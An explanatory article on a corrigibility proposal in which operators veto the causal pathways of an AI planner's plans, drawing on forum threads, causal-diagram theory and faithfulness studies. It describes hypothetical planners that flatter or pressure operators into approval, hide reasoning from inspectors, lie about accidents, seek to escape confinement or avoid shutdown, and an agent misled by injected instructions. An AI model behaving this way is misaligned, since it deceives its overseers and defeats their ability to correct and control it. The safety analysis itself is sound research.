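# Restricting an AI's plans to causal pathways its operators have approved

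## The proposal and the problem it answers

Restricting an AI to approved causal pathways is a proposed way of controlling AI systems that make plans. Before such a system acts, it lists how each plan it is considering would bring about its results. Its operators strike out the pathways they object to, and the system plans again with those that remain. Operators are the people who give the AI its task and have the right to correct it, veto its plans and shut it down. The proposal belongs to the study of corrigibility, a branch of AI safety research on how to build AIs that people can correct and switch off. Most of the writing on the proposal is informal and appears on internet forums, although some of the proposal's steps have mathematical counterparts.

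### How a planner comes to choose unwanted means

A planner is a system, or part of one, that predicts the results of possible courses of action and selects among them. A chess program, for example, tries out moves on an internal board, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. *Paying the corrigibility tax* (2023), a forum essay, divides this work among three components. A world modeller predicts the state of the world that follows an action. An evaluation function rates that state. A pruning component (the essay reserves the word "planner" for this one) picks which actions to search through, and may decide whether to carry out an action or only simulate it. Any of these could be a large neural network, a hand-written program or a person. For instance, the evaluation function could be a person who reads a description of the predicted state and scores it.

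The rating is of the predicted state and, unless the designers add something, does not depend on how that state came about. Two plans that end equally well score equally, and if one is slightly more reliable, the search picks it, even if everyone involved would have rejected it immediately. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes this default as agents maximising their expected return "by any means necessary".

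A commenter in the forum discussion *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* noted that someone who wants a fusion power plant might describe the goal as a machine that takes in water and puts out helium and electricity. A battery and a leaking balloon also put out electricity and helium, and they are much easier to build.

The problem grows with the planner's ability. A weak planner considers a few plans that resemble what people already do, but a strong one considers far more, and people cannot forbid a method in advance if they haven't thought of it. The planner also predicts people's behaviour, so if a plan needs someone's approval to succeed, influencing that person's judgement is an available method, just as improving the design is.

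### What "corrigible" means

An AI is corrigible when it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them into or out of doing so. An AI that tricks its operators into shutting it down is not corrigible, because it has also taken the decision away from them.

Giving an AI a harmless goal does not make it corrigible. A planner whose goal is to make a cheap new material will predict that it will make none once it is switched off. Plans that keep it running therefore tend to score higher than plans that allow a shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Plans that let anyone replace its goal tend to score lower for the same reason.

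The proposal relies on the operators' judgement to veto bad pathways, so the pathways that run through their own beliefs and feelings are especially important. An AI that could charm its operators into approving a bad pathway would pass the check and be no more corrigible than before.

### Three plans for one task

Suppose operators ask an AI for a cheap material that captures carbon dioxide, and the AI comes up with three plans. The *conventional plan* adapts an existing chemical plant to make the material. The *nanofactory plan* builds molecular machinery that assembles the material very cheaply and can also make other things. The *flattering plan* offers a slightly worse design than the conventional one, in a message written to appeal to the operators' vanity.

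A causal pathway is a chain of causes and effects from the AI's action to an outcome. A pathway is a means pathway if the plan relies on it to reach the goal. A side effect is a result of the plan that contributes nothing to the goal. A rough test is to imagine cutting the chain. If the plan then fails or does worse, the chain was a means, and if the plan does just as well, the result was a side effect.

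| Plan | Means pathways | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | Altered equipment makes the material in bulk, and the material binds carbon dioxide. Operators read a plain report on cost and performance, and decide to go ahead. | The plant gives off heat and chemical waste. Suppliers of rival materials lose orders. |
| Nanofactory | The first molecular machines build more machines. These assemble the material, which binds carbon dioxide. Operators read a plain report and decide to go ahead. | The machinery can make other things, some of them dangerous. Whoever gets hold of a machine gains that ability. |
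| Flattering | The plant makes a slightly worse material, which binds carbon dioxide. A message praises the operators' foresight; they are pleased, check the figures less carefully and approve. | The plant gives off heat and chemical waste. Operators trust the AI's next message more than they should. |

The nanofactory's machinery appears in both columns. The plan relies on the machines' ability to build other machines, which it needs to reach a useful scale, but not on their ability to make something other than the capture material. That second ability is probably what would worry the operators most.

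Some invented figures show how an unrestricted search would rank the three plans. Suppose the planner scores each plan by the chance that a working material goes into use, which is the chance that the design works multiplied by the chance that the operators adopt it. The conventional plan scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The nanofactory plan scores 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, assuming the operators see only a specification and a very low price. The flattering plan has the design least likely to work, but the operators are almost certain to adopt it, so it scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The planner therefore picks the flattering plan, which is the correct choice under this scoring rule, and ranks the nanofactory plan second.

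### The loop

The proposed remedy runs in four steps.

1. **Generate.** The planner produces several candidate plans and carries out none of them.
2. **List.** For each candidate, the AI writes out the causal pathways from its actions to their outcomes, and marks which are means and which are side effects.
3. **Veto.** The operators read the lists and strike out the pathways they do not accept. They may work from a blacklist, which permits everything except what is on it, or from a whitelist, which permits only what is on it.
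4. **Plan again.** The planner searches once more without relying on any struck pathway. New candidates go back to the second step.

The loop ends when the operators accept a plan and all its pathways, or when they decide that no acceptable plan is left and drop the task.

In the example, the operators veto two pathways, approval won by praise and machines that build more machines. The nanofactory plan can no longer reach a useful scale, so its score collapses. The design from the flattering plan is still allowed, but it must be presented with a plain report. Its chance of adoption therefore falls to that of the conventional plan, and its score falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The conventional plan now scores highest, at 0.54. By the planner's estimate, the veto lowers the chance of success by 0.22, although much of the lost score depended on consent the operators would have regretted giving.

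The operators veto causal pathways, though vetoing whole plans would be simpler. If they had rejected only the flattering plan, the planner could have resubmitted the same design with a different compliment. Vetoing the pathway rules out every message that would work the same way, provided the pathway is described broadly enough to include them.

The fourth step also needs a precise definition in the planner. In Farquhar and colleagues' formal version, the agent pursues only the part of its expected return that does not come through protected parts of the world.

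### Where the parts come from

No single text seems to set out all four steps. The loop combines pieces that several people wrote separately, many in one forum thread from June 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) opened that thread. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had recently published a catalogue of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, and the top-rated comment under it claimed that many other people could have written the same thing. He answered with a test, though he said he did not much believe in such tests. As part of an online novel that he was writing with others, he was drafting a list of principles for a limited AI, one that could carry out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. The draft had taken him an afternoon and came to 2,169 words. He invited readers to do better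 before he published it in a day or so. (A "tag" is one author's turn in a story of this kind.)

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction, and gave the example of an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. The AI can report the accident, tidy up and keep quiet, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a similar vase and lie about it thoroughly. The owner would like each option less than the one before, but would never notice the last one and so would rate it highest.

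Christiano concluded that highly rated behaviour falls into two clusters with lower-rated behaviour between them, which makes the line between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour less arbitrary than it looks. He admitted that nobody could yet write down a space of behaviours in which the clusters are disconnected. In his story, honest reporting and thorough lying can both lead to a high rating, but through different causal pathways, one that informs the owner and one that relies on the owner's ignorance.

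The line closest to the proposal is in a list of corrigible behaviours posted by Lauro Langosco, who described most of the list as unoriginal. It says that the AI "doesn't optimize over causal pathways you don't want it to". Langosco's example is an AI that has to predict the consequences of a plan. Its prediction can come true because it understood the world well, or because it nudged the world to match the prediction. An accuracy score is the same in both cases, and Langosco wants to rule out the second.

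Under a later item on the same list, the AI would present its plans to humans for approval, with estimates of their consequences, as far as feasible. It would also pause and notify its operators if its work were going to mislead them about the state of the world or limit their ability to shut it down. Langosco does not explain how the AI would learn which pathways people object to. One answer is to combine the approval item with the pathway item, so that the AI lists the pathways and people tell it which ones they reject.

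Another participant approached the question as an engineer and mostly proposed safeguards outside the AI, such as special hardware, filtered network traffic and physical power switches. If such an AI proposed nanobots to solve climate change, this commenter wrote in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, people could say "no thanks, give us a different solution", even if the nanobots were 99.99% efficient and the best conventional option only 70%. The commenter's reason was that people are free to reject whatever they cannot verify, and that they should also reject plans too complex for humans to understand. A later comment by the same engineer added that approval should hold only for the circumstances in which people gave it, so an action approved in one setting needs fresh approval in a very different one. Under this proposal, people can veto a whole plan and ask for another, which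 provides the back-and-forth of the loop, but the AI has to guess why they rejected the plan.

The engineer compared the AI to a contractor who submits designs for review. One objection to this comparison was that review can, at best, make the submitted plan safe. The contractor must also think up the plan, mostly unattended, and must want a good plan to produce an innovative one. More books and computing power would help with that, so an AI that reasons about means and ends has a reason to break out of its confinement before any operator has seen a proposal. The four-step loop has the same gap if its vetoes apply only to submitted plans and not to what the AI does while working them out.

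Other answers in the thread resemble individual steps of the proposal. One suggested training the AI to name the purpose of each step in a plan, and penalising it when a step leads to outcomes it had not named beforehand. This is roughly the proposal's listing step, with a way to practise it. The same answer suggested banning any plan that depends on predicting what the operators will do. The AI could still predict what they would think of a plan, as long as it did not use that prediction to make plans.

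Another proposal was a mechanical test. A separate system finds the humans in the AI's model of the world, and the planner evaluates each plan twice, the second time with random noise in place of the humans' predicted behaviour. A plan that works only the first time probably involves manipulation, so the planner discards it. The test would reject the flattering plan, which fails once praise no longer produces approval. But it would also reject the conventional plan, which needs operators to read a report and make a sensible decision. The test can detect that a plan depends on people, but not whether that dependence is acceptable, which the loop leaves to the operators to judge.

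### Yudkowsky's own list

Yudkowsky's version appeared soon afterwards inside the novel, *Mad Investor Chaos and the Woman of Asmodeus*. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023), an essay that expands on one of the replies in the thread, describes the setting: a world that has plans for building a limited AI in an emergency, with as many safeguards as its people have come up with by then. The closing summary of the list has fourteen principles:

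- **Taskishness:** the task has limits in space and time, and in the knowledge and effort it takes.
- **Mild optimisation:** no part of the system looks for the best solution, only for an adequate one.
- **Bounded utilities and probabilities:** no outcome counts as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones, and the system does not reason from wildly improbable possibilities.
- **Low impact:** a solution should have few effects beyond those that almost any ordinary solution would have.
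- **Myopia:** as far as possible, the system works on subtasks that look only a short time ahead.
- **Separate questioners:** the components that check for long-range effects take no part in the search for solutions.
- **Conservatism:** if an ordinary banana will do the job, the system does not engineer a special one.
- **Conceptual legibility:** the system thinks in concepts that its operators could express briefly.
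- **Operator-looping:** where the operators can do a vital piece of the thinking themselves, they do it.
- **Whitelisting:** boundaries inside the system rule things in, and do not try to rule things out.
- **Shutdownability:** the operators can switch off the system, and also the machines and plans it produces.
- **Behaviourism:** the system does not model other minds in accurate detail.
- **Separation in design space:** no small error, such as a flipped sign, turns the system into one that works against its operators' real values.
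- **Domaining:** the system learns only what its task requires, and keeps fields of knowledge apart where it can.

Operator-looping and whitelisting are the principles closest to the proposal. Operators can decide for themselves which means are acceptable, at least under Yudkowsky's conditions that the subtask is legible to them and that their involvement does not slow the system until it is useless. He states whitelisting as a rule about boundaries in the system's thinking and in its picture of the world, so applying it to a plan's causal pathways is an extension, though a natural one. The principle of separate questioners also suggests that the component that lists a plan's pathways should not be the one that searched for the plan.

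Two of the other principles, behaviourism and domaining, are in tension with the proposal. To report that a message works by flattering its readers, an AI needs a fairly good model of how those readers respond to flattery. Under behaviourism, the AI would not have that model. Domaining would at least keep the model out of the design work. In Yudkowsky's example, a system working out how to build a molecular manipulator should not be reasoning about its operators at the same time. An AI without such a model could hardly devise the flattering plan, but it also could not warn anyone that a report it had written in good faith happened to flatter them.

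In a proposal similar to the loop, humans write the pathway themselves. The opening post of *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* assumes an AI whose model of the world consists of variables that are localised in space and match concepts people care about. The post proposes drawing a boundary around a region that contains the machinery the AI controls, and describing the goal as a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what) that fits inside the boundary. The AI then chooses actions that make the real contents of the region behave as the graph does. The post uses the fusion plant as its example.

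One critic objected that a plant built this way might leak radiation, and that whoever wrote the goal would have to remember to limit radiation, toxic chemicals, waste heat and anything else that could escape from the region. That leaves the work to humans. Another commenter asked whether this was so bad, since people could set smaller subtasks, such as one auxiliary power system at a time, and check each result with the help of other AI models. To keep the reviewers alert, another model could add obviously sabotaged designs to the queue, much as airport screeners are sometimes shown a digitally inserted image of a gun. The loop shifts some of this work back to the AI, which has to write down the pathways, but people still have to read them.

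## Listing the causal pathways of a plan

The listing step takes a plan and the planner's world model and should produce a list of means and side effects that operators can read and judge in a reasonable time. The world model already contains much of the information for this list, because the planner had to predict how the plan would reach the goal in order to score it. A graphical test can partly separate the means from the side effects. Shortening the list without hiding anything is harder, and nobody can yet guarantee that a trained AI will fill it in truthfully.

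### Causal influence diagrams

The test works on a causal influence diagram, a graph in which every node is a variable and every arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*). An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The graph contains no loops, and it shows which variables affect which others but not how strongly. With probabilities added, it can be used to calculate the expected utility of any policy, or rule for making the decisions.

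The paper's example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. Fitness also depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Everitt and colleagues ask which variables such an agent would gain from controlling. Their test requires only a chain of arrows from the variable to a utility, after removing the arrows that bring useless information to the decision. Physical activity passes because it affects fitness. But the program cannot change how active the user is in this diagram, so activity does not belong in a list of its plan's pathways.

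Everitt, Ryan Carey and several co-authors closed that gap in 2021 with the instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to its goal. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an extended version with proofs. In a diagram with one decision, the incentive is possible only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. If such a path exists, some set of probabilities on the same graph produces the incentive, so no test based on the graph alone could rule out more cases.

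The definition behind the test is a thought experiment. Let the agent follow its best policy, but give the variable W the value it would have had under some other decision d, which Carey writes as W_d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on W if this substitution changes its expected utility U under every optimal policy:

E[U with W set to W_d] ≠ E[U]

This makes precise the rough test of cutting a chain and seeing whether the plan does worse.

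### The test applied to the three plans

In the carbon-capture example, the decision is which plan to submit and with what message, and the goal is to get a working material into use. Suppose the nanofactory also produces toxic waste that doesn't affect how well the material works, and the operators don't hear about it. The test for a single variable consists of two questions, and the variable can be a means only if the answer to both is yes.

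| Variable | Does the decision affect it? | Does it affect whether the material goes into use? | Can it be a means? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the material works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the operators know about cost and performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How flattered the operators feel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operators' budget, fixed in advance | No | Yes | No |
| Toxic waste from the nanofactory | Yes | No | No |
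| Orders that rival suppliers lose | Yes | No | No |

The test therefore identifies the operators' vanity as a causal pathway. With the invented figures from earlier, the incentive to flatter them is real and not merely possible. The flattering plan scores 0.76, but the same design would score 0.48 if the operators felt only as flattered as a plain report would have left them. The difference of 0.28 comes from their mood.

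The test does not flag the nanofactory's waste. Once the operators have vetoed praise, the nanofactory plan is the planner's best option, with a score of 0.665. Setting its waste to the conventional plant's level leaves the score unchanged, because the planner's goal does not depend on the waste. For the same reason, the test does not flag the machines' ability to make dangerous things as well as the capture material. If the operators were going to learn about the waste and might refuse the plan because of it, a causal path would run from the decision through the waste to the goal. The test would then flag both the waste and the operators' knowledge of it, since the planner could gain by producing less waste or by not telling them about it.

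The list therefore needs a second part for side effects. Carey has a matching concept, the impact incentive, which applies when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The graphical condition is much looser. The decision must affect both the variable and the goal, but the variable need not lie on a path from the decision to the goal. The waste and the lost orders both meet this condition, but so does almost everything else. A contributor to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* imagined a robot carefully moving a stack of plates, and pointed out that even this changes the memories of the person watching, the reflected light and the movement of the air. The second part of the list needs a cut-off based on some measure of how large or harmful a side effect is.

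The diagram also doesn't show how much each pathway contributes to the score. A pathway worth 0.28 looks the same as one worth 0.001, and Carey notes that a path shows only that an incentive is compatible with the graph. If the planner has a numerical model, the list could give the loss in score beside each entry, as in the calculation for flattery. The method also depends on someone knowing which variables affect which, and a missing arrow can hide a dangerous pathway.

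Even if the diagram's arrows are correct, whether something is a means can depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, in which a system estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as the agent and the reward as its goal, the next state of the world lies on the path to the goal and is a means. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, and the estimate is its goal, the next state of the world is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, so an AI that draws its own diagram could move a pathway into the less alarming part of the list without stating anything false. Operators would therefore have to read both parts.

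Most plans also involve more than one decision. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9, which an agent opens by setting two digits in turn. The second digit matters if the agent has set the first to 9, but if it has set the first to 8, nothing it does next can open the lock, so it has no incentive to control the second. What a step relies on can therefore depend on what the agent does at the other steps. The graphical test can still rule out incentives if every other decision is treated as a chance event. If no path then runs from the decision being tested through a variable to the goal, no choice at the other steps can create an incentive to control that variable.

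### Too many paths to read

A correct list can still be too long to be useful. Suppose the variables between the decision and the goal form five layers of ten, with an arrow from every variable to every variable in the next layer. A path takes one variable from each layer, so the 50 variables produce 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 paths. An operator who spent ten seconds on each path would need about 278 hours. A sixth layer of ten variables would increase the number of paths to a million.

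Operators could instead judge the 50 variables in a morning, but each variable lies on 10,000 of the paths, and vetoing it removes them all. In the running example, every pathway through the operators' minds, honest or not, passes through the variable "the operators approve", so vetoing it would forbid the AI to persuade anyone of anything. Vetoing "how flattered the operators feel" does what they want, but only because someone made that feeling a separate variable.

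The other option is to judge types of pathway. If the ten variables in each layer fall into two groups of five, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 types, each covering 3,125 individual paths. A list of that length fits on a page or two, but one acceptable description may now cover 3,124 harmless paths and a bad one. For example, "The operators read a message about the plan and approve it" describes all three plans in the example, so the operators can't rule out flattery by rejecting that entry without also ruling out the plain report.

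Coarse grouping can also add pathways to the diagram that do not exist in reality. Suppose the plant's waste turns a river brown, and the river's depth limits how many barges can deliver raw materials. If a single node called "the river" stands for both colour and depth, the diagram contains a path from the decision through the river to the goal, although the water's colour does not affect its depth. Carey's theorem avoids this mistake because it covers groups of variables without merging them in the graph. But it flags a whole group if any member lies on a path, so operators must still check which members do.

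A workable list would probably have broad entries for machinery and chemistry and much narrower ones wherever a pathway affects people or the AI's own ability to act. Somebody has to choose where to split the entries, and if the AI does, it also decides which differences the operators see.

### Entries that people can understand

The nodes so far have had convenient names, but a neural network that has learned its own model of the world might not contain anything that corresponds to "how flattered the operators feel". It may predict their behaviour from thousands of internal quantities that match no human concept. This is why Yudkowsky's list includes conceptual legibility. If the system uses concepts close to those of its operators, they can inspect its internal state and work out what a piece of reasoning is about.

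He contrasts this with an AI that tries to explain a plan beyond human understanding. Such an AI sends its operators a text with the goal of putting their brains into a state that counts as "understanding", which Yudkowsky regards as obviously dangerous. If approval helps the plan succeed, and a feeling of understanding makes approval more likely, then in the influence diagram that feeling lies on a path from the AI's decision to its goal. The AI may therefore have an incentive to produce the feeling with whatever text does it best. Suppose that a true account of the nanofactory takes an hour to read and leaves the operators uneasy, while a comparison with yeast, which also copies itself and then makes something useful, takes a minute and leaves them satisfied. An AI searching for the more convincing explanation would pick the comparison, even though it leaves out that a nanofactory, unlike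 yeast, could be reprogrammed to build weapons.

One answer in the 2022 thread suggested testing plans with weaker AIs instead of relying on a human reader's feelings. Its author wanted plans simple enough for a much weaker AI to predict their effects, and proposed rewarding the planner when the effects it states match those that several weaker, differently built AIs predict from the same plan. To mislead, the planner would then have to deceive deliberately, which the author hoped other tools could detect more easily. The check seems most useful for conventional plans. If the weaker AIs could not predict a plan's real effects, the plan would either fail despite being described honestly or pass because the planner had learned to state what they would predict.

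Another contributor worried that words would change their meaning as the AI learns, and proposed that the part of the AI that models the world keep a fixed set of concepts. If the AI needs new concepts, it builds a second model and leaves the old one running. The new model must predict the old one's outputs about anything the operators have marked as important. Without a safeguard like this, a ban on "influencing staff by flattery" could stop working because it no longer matched any of the AI's concepts.

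### Penalising what the AI leaves out

As mentioned earlier, the same contributor suggested penalising the AI for outcomes it had not named in advance. This gives the AI a reason to write complete lists, but it would also encourage endless ones, because the AI is penalised only for leaving outcomes out.

A small penalty for each entry would shorten the list, but the AI would then leave out unlikely outcomes, including harmful ones. Suppose the AI loses c points for naming an outcome and L points if the outcome occurs unnamed. Leaving out an outcome with probability p loses it pL points on average, so it does best to name the outcome only when p is greater than c/L. If c is 1 and L is 20, it lists everything with a probability above 5% and omits a 1% chance that a thief walks off with one of the nanofactory's machines. Larger penalties for worse outcomes would put the theft back on the list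 (an L of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1%), but people would then have to decide in advance which outcomes are bad, when they were supposed to learn from the list about outcomes they had not thought of.

The penalty also depends on someone noticing the outcome. People can notice waste in a river or parts that arrive late, and the AI can practise on thousands of small tasks where mistakes do little harm. The penalty works badly for plans that people can try only once, and worst for influence on the operators themselves. Operators whom a message has flattered into approving a plan will usually believe that the figures convinced them. They would not record the flattery as an unnamed outcome, so the training would teach the AI that it can leave flattery off its list without being penalised.

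### Eliciting what the model knows

In that last case, the AI may well represent the fact that its message flatters people. Getting such information out of a model when its trainers cannot check the answer is a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Training on questions that people can check does not solve it. A model that reports the information it has and a model that reports what its trainers would believe give the same answers, and so receive the same reward, whenever the trainers are right. Their answers differ only where the trainers are wrong, and those are the cases for which the operators need the list.

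Christiano, who told the broken vase story in the same thread, suspected that corrigibility and ELK share their core difficulties, and he thought it usually better to work on ELK because its goal is clearer. Honestly reporting what is going on seemed to him close to the essence of corrigibility, and lying about tampered sensors seemed its central failure. He extended the vase story to tools that let people inspect an AI's thoughts. An AI that ignores the tools does well, one that clumsily tries to hide its reasoning does badly, and one that hides all the evidence gets a perfect rating. So looking inside the model does not automatically solve the problem if the AI can learn what the inspectors look for.

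Christiano mentioned the idea of telling honest reporters from dishonest ones by demanding consistent answers to many questions and looking for the reporter that has to work hard to keep an elaborate set of lies consistent. He thought the idea pointed at something important but did not expect it to work.

### How faithful written reasoning is

One possible source for the list is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current language models write out before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Their experiments test whether a model can report why it preferred one output to another, which the list also requires, but they do not test lists of a plan's effects.

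In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' summary, reports that Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. The researchers concluded that reading the reasoning is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least on tasks that a model could do without writing anything down.

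*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or gave the user's opinion (53.9%). These low rates are discouraging for the loop, because social influence is one of the things operators most need to hear about, although in this study the user was influencing the model.

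Where operators look also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a keyword search for the hint in the reasoning and final answers of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. A keyword is weak evidence that the model admitted being influenced, but the gap is large. If the AI lists its pathways in a polished final report, operators should ask for its working notes too.

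These percentages depend on how they are measured as well as on the model. Young cites his earlier work, in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Later tests of R1 on comparable questions also gave rates far above 39%, probably partly because they used different judges.

Researchers also disagree about whether mentioning the hint is the right thing to measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It adds that a simple word search can also give false positives, since a model may mention the hint in a final check when the hint played no part in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a low rate of mentioning the hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but warns that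 a high rate does not guarantee that the model stated every important cause. This warning is the more serious point for a list of pathways, because a list whose entries are all true can still omit a pathway that works by appealing to the operators' vanity.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a stricter standard, expressed as a small causal diagram: the prompt should affect the answer only through the written reasoning. If the loop met an equivalent standard, the planner's choice of plan would depend only on what is on its list.

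Other researchers compare a model's explanation with the causes they find by experiment. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) used a second language model to change one concept at a time in a question, such as a detail about a person or a piece of medical evidence, and estimated how much each concept affected the answer. The explanations sometimes hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

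Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation on ordinary user conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating AI renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. The researchers collected many such edits and asked a strong AI to predict which would change a model's behaviour.

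Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve those predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a real effect. This is a poor result for reading causal pathways directly out of a neural network. However, the test covered only tools that observe the network and excluded those that intervene on it, because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

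Training models on the results of such experiments helped more. They became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, including on types of question they had not seen in training. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak AI readers and misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models mostly ran without written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

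The same study found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. A different model, trained on the same data about it, predicted its reactions equally well. This weakens the case for having the planner write its own list, and a separate AI would at least have less to gain from making the list attractive. Whoever writes the list, operators can test an entry if the planner has a world model they can run. For example, they can reset the operators' mood in the model to what a plain report would produce and see whether the score falls from 0.76 to 0.48. The test is only as good as the world model, because the plan's effects exist only in that model until someone carries out the plan.

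## The operators' veto

After the AI lists a plan's causal pathways, the operators decide which ones the planner may use. Even a complete and truthful list does little good if the operators approve it without noticing a dangerous pathway. How well the veto works depends on what the operators see, how they can respond, and how hard the planner searches for a plan they will approve.

### What the operators see

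Most AI agents that ask for approval do so one action at a time, and a harmful pathway may not show in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

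The researchers tried four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
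| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. It is still the most relevant comparison for the loop, because a statement of the consequence resembles an entry in a list of pathways. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the screen stated the consequence. An entry such as "the message leads to approval" is therefore probably too short. The operators also need the steps in between, which are that praise improves their mood and they then check the figures less carefully.

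### The answers open to them

Operators can simply approve or reject a pathway. They can also approve it for the current context only, an option the engineer in the 2022 thread wanted.

Suppose the operators let the conventional plant discharge warm water into a river in winter, when the river is high. An approval tied to its context would record the volume discharged and a minimum river level. If the river fell below that level in summer, the planner would have to treat the pathway as unapproved and ask again.

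Existing software rarely works this way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents. Some let users choose "always", "once" or "never", as phones do. A permission granted "always" stays in force when circumstances change, while one granted "once" makes users answer the same question again even when nothing has changed. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission later. Two others turn a user's decisions into lasting rules that the user cannot undo, and Michael and Roesner criticise the assumption that one decision holds for all future circumstances.

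Treating an old approval as permission for a new action is also a common mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, the classifier approved 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

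Operators may also want to correct a plan instead of sending it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of an action, or add information, before it runs. In the carbon-capture example, the operators could replace the flattering message with a plain report themselves. The corrected plan would still need a new list, because changing one part of a plan can open a pathway elsewhere.

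### Blacklists and the nearest unblocked strategy

When a blacklist bars a planner from one route, the planner takes the most similar route still open. Alignment researchers call this weakness of blacklists the nearest unblocked strategy. It arises because the planner still has its original reason for choosing the vetoed route, and similar routes usually work almost as well.

The flattering plan shows the problem. Its design works with probability 0.8, and praise raises the chance of adoption to 0.95. Suppose the operators ban praise, and then ban each new trick as they notice it (the later figures are invented, like the earlier ones):

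| Banned so far | What the planner's next message does | Chance of adoption | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Praises the operators' foresight | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Praise | Hints that a rival company will build the plant first | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| Praise, rivalry | Arrives an hour before the decision is due | 0.88 | 0.704 |
| Praise, rivalry, time pressure | Quotes the operators' past promises, so that refusing looks inconsistent | 0.85 | 0.68 |

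After three sensible vetoes, the planner has lost only 0.08 of its score and is still manipulating people. The honest conventional plan scores 0.54, so a trick beats that plan if it gets this inferior design adopted more than 67.5% of the time (0.54 ÷ 0.8 = 0.675). If the planner uses the trick to promote the better conventional design instead, the adoption rate only has to exceed the 60% that a plain report achieves.

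If the planner had only twenty possible messages, the operators could prevent manipulation by reading them all, but the number of possible messages is practically unlimited. Manipulation would also gain the planner nothing if it valued informed consent as its operators do, but operators who could write down everything they value would have much less need of a veto.

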